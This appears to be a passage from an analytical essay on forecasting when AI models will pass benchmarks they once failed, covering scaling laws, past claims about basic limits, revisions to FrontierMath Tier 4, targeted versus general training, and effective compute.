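If ten times the compute halves the negative logarithm of the score, a score of 25% becomes 50%, and another tenfold increase makes it 71%. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and forecast scores for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute used in fitting. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K.

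Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their formula therefore becomes useful once a model has started to pass. Forecasting is much easier at that stage. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on a programming test using models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, while the emergence law, which is meant to forecast the start of the rise, worked only up to about four times the compute of the models it was based on.

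### Past claims about basic limits

Several failures that researchers attributed to a basic limit were later partly or fully overcome. Lakretz and colleagues drew this conclusion about nested sentences in 2021, but a larger model handled them after seeing two examples. Dziri and colleagues reported a failure at multiplication in 2023, and other training methods overcame much of it. Apple's researchers used the Tower of Hanoi as evidence of a basic limit in 2025, but later that year a system solved it by prompting a small model for one move at a time.

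A larger model may have helped with the nested sentences. In the other two cases, a new training method or a new way of running the model helped, so a forecast based on model size would have missed the improvement. Neither change fully answered the original claim.

A ceiling for current models is a more modest claim, but it can also mislead. When GPT-5 was among the leading models, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted how many of FrontierMath's very hard mathematics problems any model had solved in repeated attempts. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that more attempts would not help much. But ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model had, so some of the apparent ceiling was probably due to missing information. Epoch AI, the research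 organization behind FrontierMath, later found errors in 42% of the problems, so some may have been out of reach only because of those errors.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about what a transformer can compute in one pass still stands because it holds under stated conditions and doesn't imply failure on any particular exam. The reversal curse also partly persisted in Calderon and colleagues' 2026 tests, but training on reversed text reduces it, so its persistence is not evidence of an architectural limit.

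AI models have failed more recently at research mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. AI had already settled other open problems by then, including the unit distance conjecture in May, so the low scores show how hard these problems were at that budget and give no reason to expect the failure to last.

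These examples overrepresent claims about limits that were later overturned, because researchers are more likely to revisit a failure when a new model has overcome it. The examples still show that a low score, even from every leading model, is weak evidence that models will never pass a task.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, and some of its problems would take a specialist days. henry's (2026) *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Between those dates, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%.

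The test changed along with the models. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem in November 2025 because they were increasingly running out. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed errors in two problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a larger revision in June 2026, which corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven.

The revision makes the last jump look bigger than it was. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems (38%) in the original version. If it failed every flawed problem because of the flaw, it solved 18 of about 30 sound ones, or around 60%. That is an upper estimate, since some flaws may not have affected the score. A rise from 60% to 97.6% would still be large, but much smaller than a rise from 38%.

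A leak is another possible explanation, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. The difference was not statistically significant, but a leak would have produced one in the opposite direction. Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised version, so it missed at most one of the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Memorized solutions can't explain its success on those problems.

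Even if no answers leaked, Astra may have had better training data than earlier models. It may have trained on far more advanced mathematics, or practised on many similar problems with automatic checks. A model can also find information during the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let the model skip much of the intended work.

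Models could also solve some problems before they could solve them reliably. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run and eight across two runs. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems in one run, and a version of GPT-5.4 that used less computing power per answer solved the same share at least once in ten runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment without separating their effects, so outsiders can't tell how much data, size or method contributed to the improvement. OpenAI could test this by giving an older model Astra's reinforcement learning, or by training a smaller model on Astra's data. If the older model then passed most of Tier 4, its earlier failures would have come from a lack of suitable training, not from too few parameters.

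The software around a model can make as much difference as a new model. EconoTimes (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up but 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. A forecast has to name the set-up, or people could disagree about whether it came true.

### General improvement or targeted training

A forecast also depends on why models are improving. If they are getting better at most tasks together, they should eventually pass a failed task even if nobody trains them for it. If developers mainly train models on tasks they value, progress on those tasks is a poor guide to progress on others.

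The best evidence for general improvement is that scores on different tests rise together. Ruan and colleagues found that a single component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and Zhang and colleagues found an even stronger common factor after giving models equal practice. These studies mostly compared models that had little or no reinforcement learning, the stage where developers can most easily target particular tasks.

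More recent trends are harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Better reasoning could help with almost any task, but the index depends on benchmarks, and developers have good reason to train for the skills benchmarks measure.

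There is also direct evidence of specialization. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gaps are only a few points, so the two models have different strengths but a similar overall level.

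A test of research mathematics shows a wider gap. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems with known, short solutions. The best system solved nine. Only one system was built on a model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, and it made major errors in every answer it submitted. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, so it was about ten months behind. On general benchmarks in May, models with downloadable weights lagged by only about four months.

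Targeted training could explain this, either because the leading companies trained their models heavily on research mathematics or because the makers of open models concentrated on popular benchmarks. But a small error can invalidate a long proof, so a modest difference in general ability could also produce a wide gap in complete solutions. The test included only one open-weight system, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

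Familiarity with past cases may help models on cybersecurity tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. If the new flaws were as hard as the old ones, most of the drop would come from the model's exposure to the old ones in training. Without a check on their difficulty, the comparison is only suggestive.

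General ability and targeted training probably both affect when a model passes a task it once failed. General ability roughly determines which tasks a model can do at all, and targeted training determines which of those it does reliably. Progress will probably be faster on tasks that are valuable and easy to check automatically, such as mathematics and programming. Tasks that nobody trains for may take longer, but general improvement can still make models able to do them, including dangerous tasks that developers would prefer their models to fail.

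### Why compute alone is a poor guide

In the December 2026 note, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with less compute, has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) states that this total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

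Forecasters often combine the two sources of progress in a measure called *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a task needs $R$ times more effective compute, actual compute grows by a factor $g_C$ each year and efficiency by a factor $g_A$, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g_C + \ln g_A}$$

In the APPS forecast, the model needed to grow from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters, which takes about 4.6 times the compute if the number of training tokens stays the same. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about 4.5-fold a year for useful tasks, but somewhat less than threefold for pretraining loss. The lower figure fits better because the emergence law uses loss. At threefold a year, the wait would be about 17 months with no increase in compute, or about eight months if compute also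 tripled each year. In the first case, a forecast based only on the size of training runs would miss the pass.

The formula treats efficiency and compute as independent, but many new methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that such a method may barely help a small model but save a lot of compute on a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Using the transformer was equivalent to increasing compute about sixfold at $10^{15}$ operations and 28-fold at $10^{17}$. If training runs stopped growing, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too, and a forecast that held $g_A$ constant would give too early a date.

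Developers can also adopt a new method at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, observes that progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 for OpenAI, but only in late 2025 for Anthropic. It suggests that this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. A forecast based on the whole industry's compute would have missed both the speedup and Anthropic's delay.

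Compute affects progress in another way, because researchers need it to test new methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Doubling research compute with the same labor would then speed up progress by about 37%. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts that share below half once the model includes the extra compute Anthropic would have had reason to buy. If the lower estimate is right, a forecast based only on the size of the largest training run leaves out much of the compute that matters.

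Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. The estimates cover only pretraining methods, and the amount of compute needed for the most compute-intensive innovations doubled each year, so a limit could matter more in future. Even so, a cap on training compute would not guarantee that a model of a given size keeps failing a task, because better methods or data could still enable it to pass.
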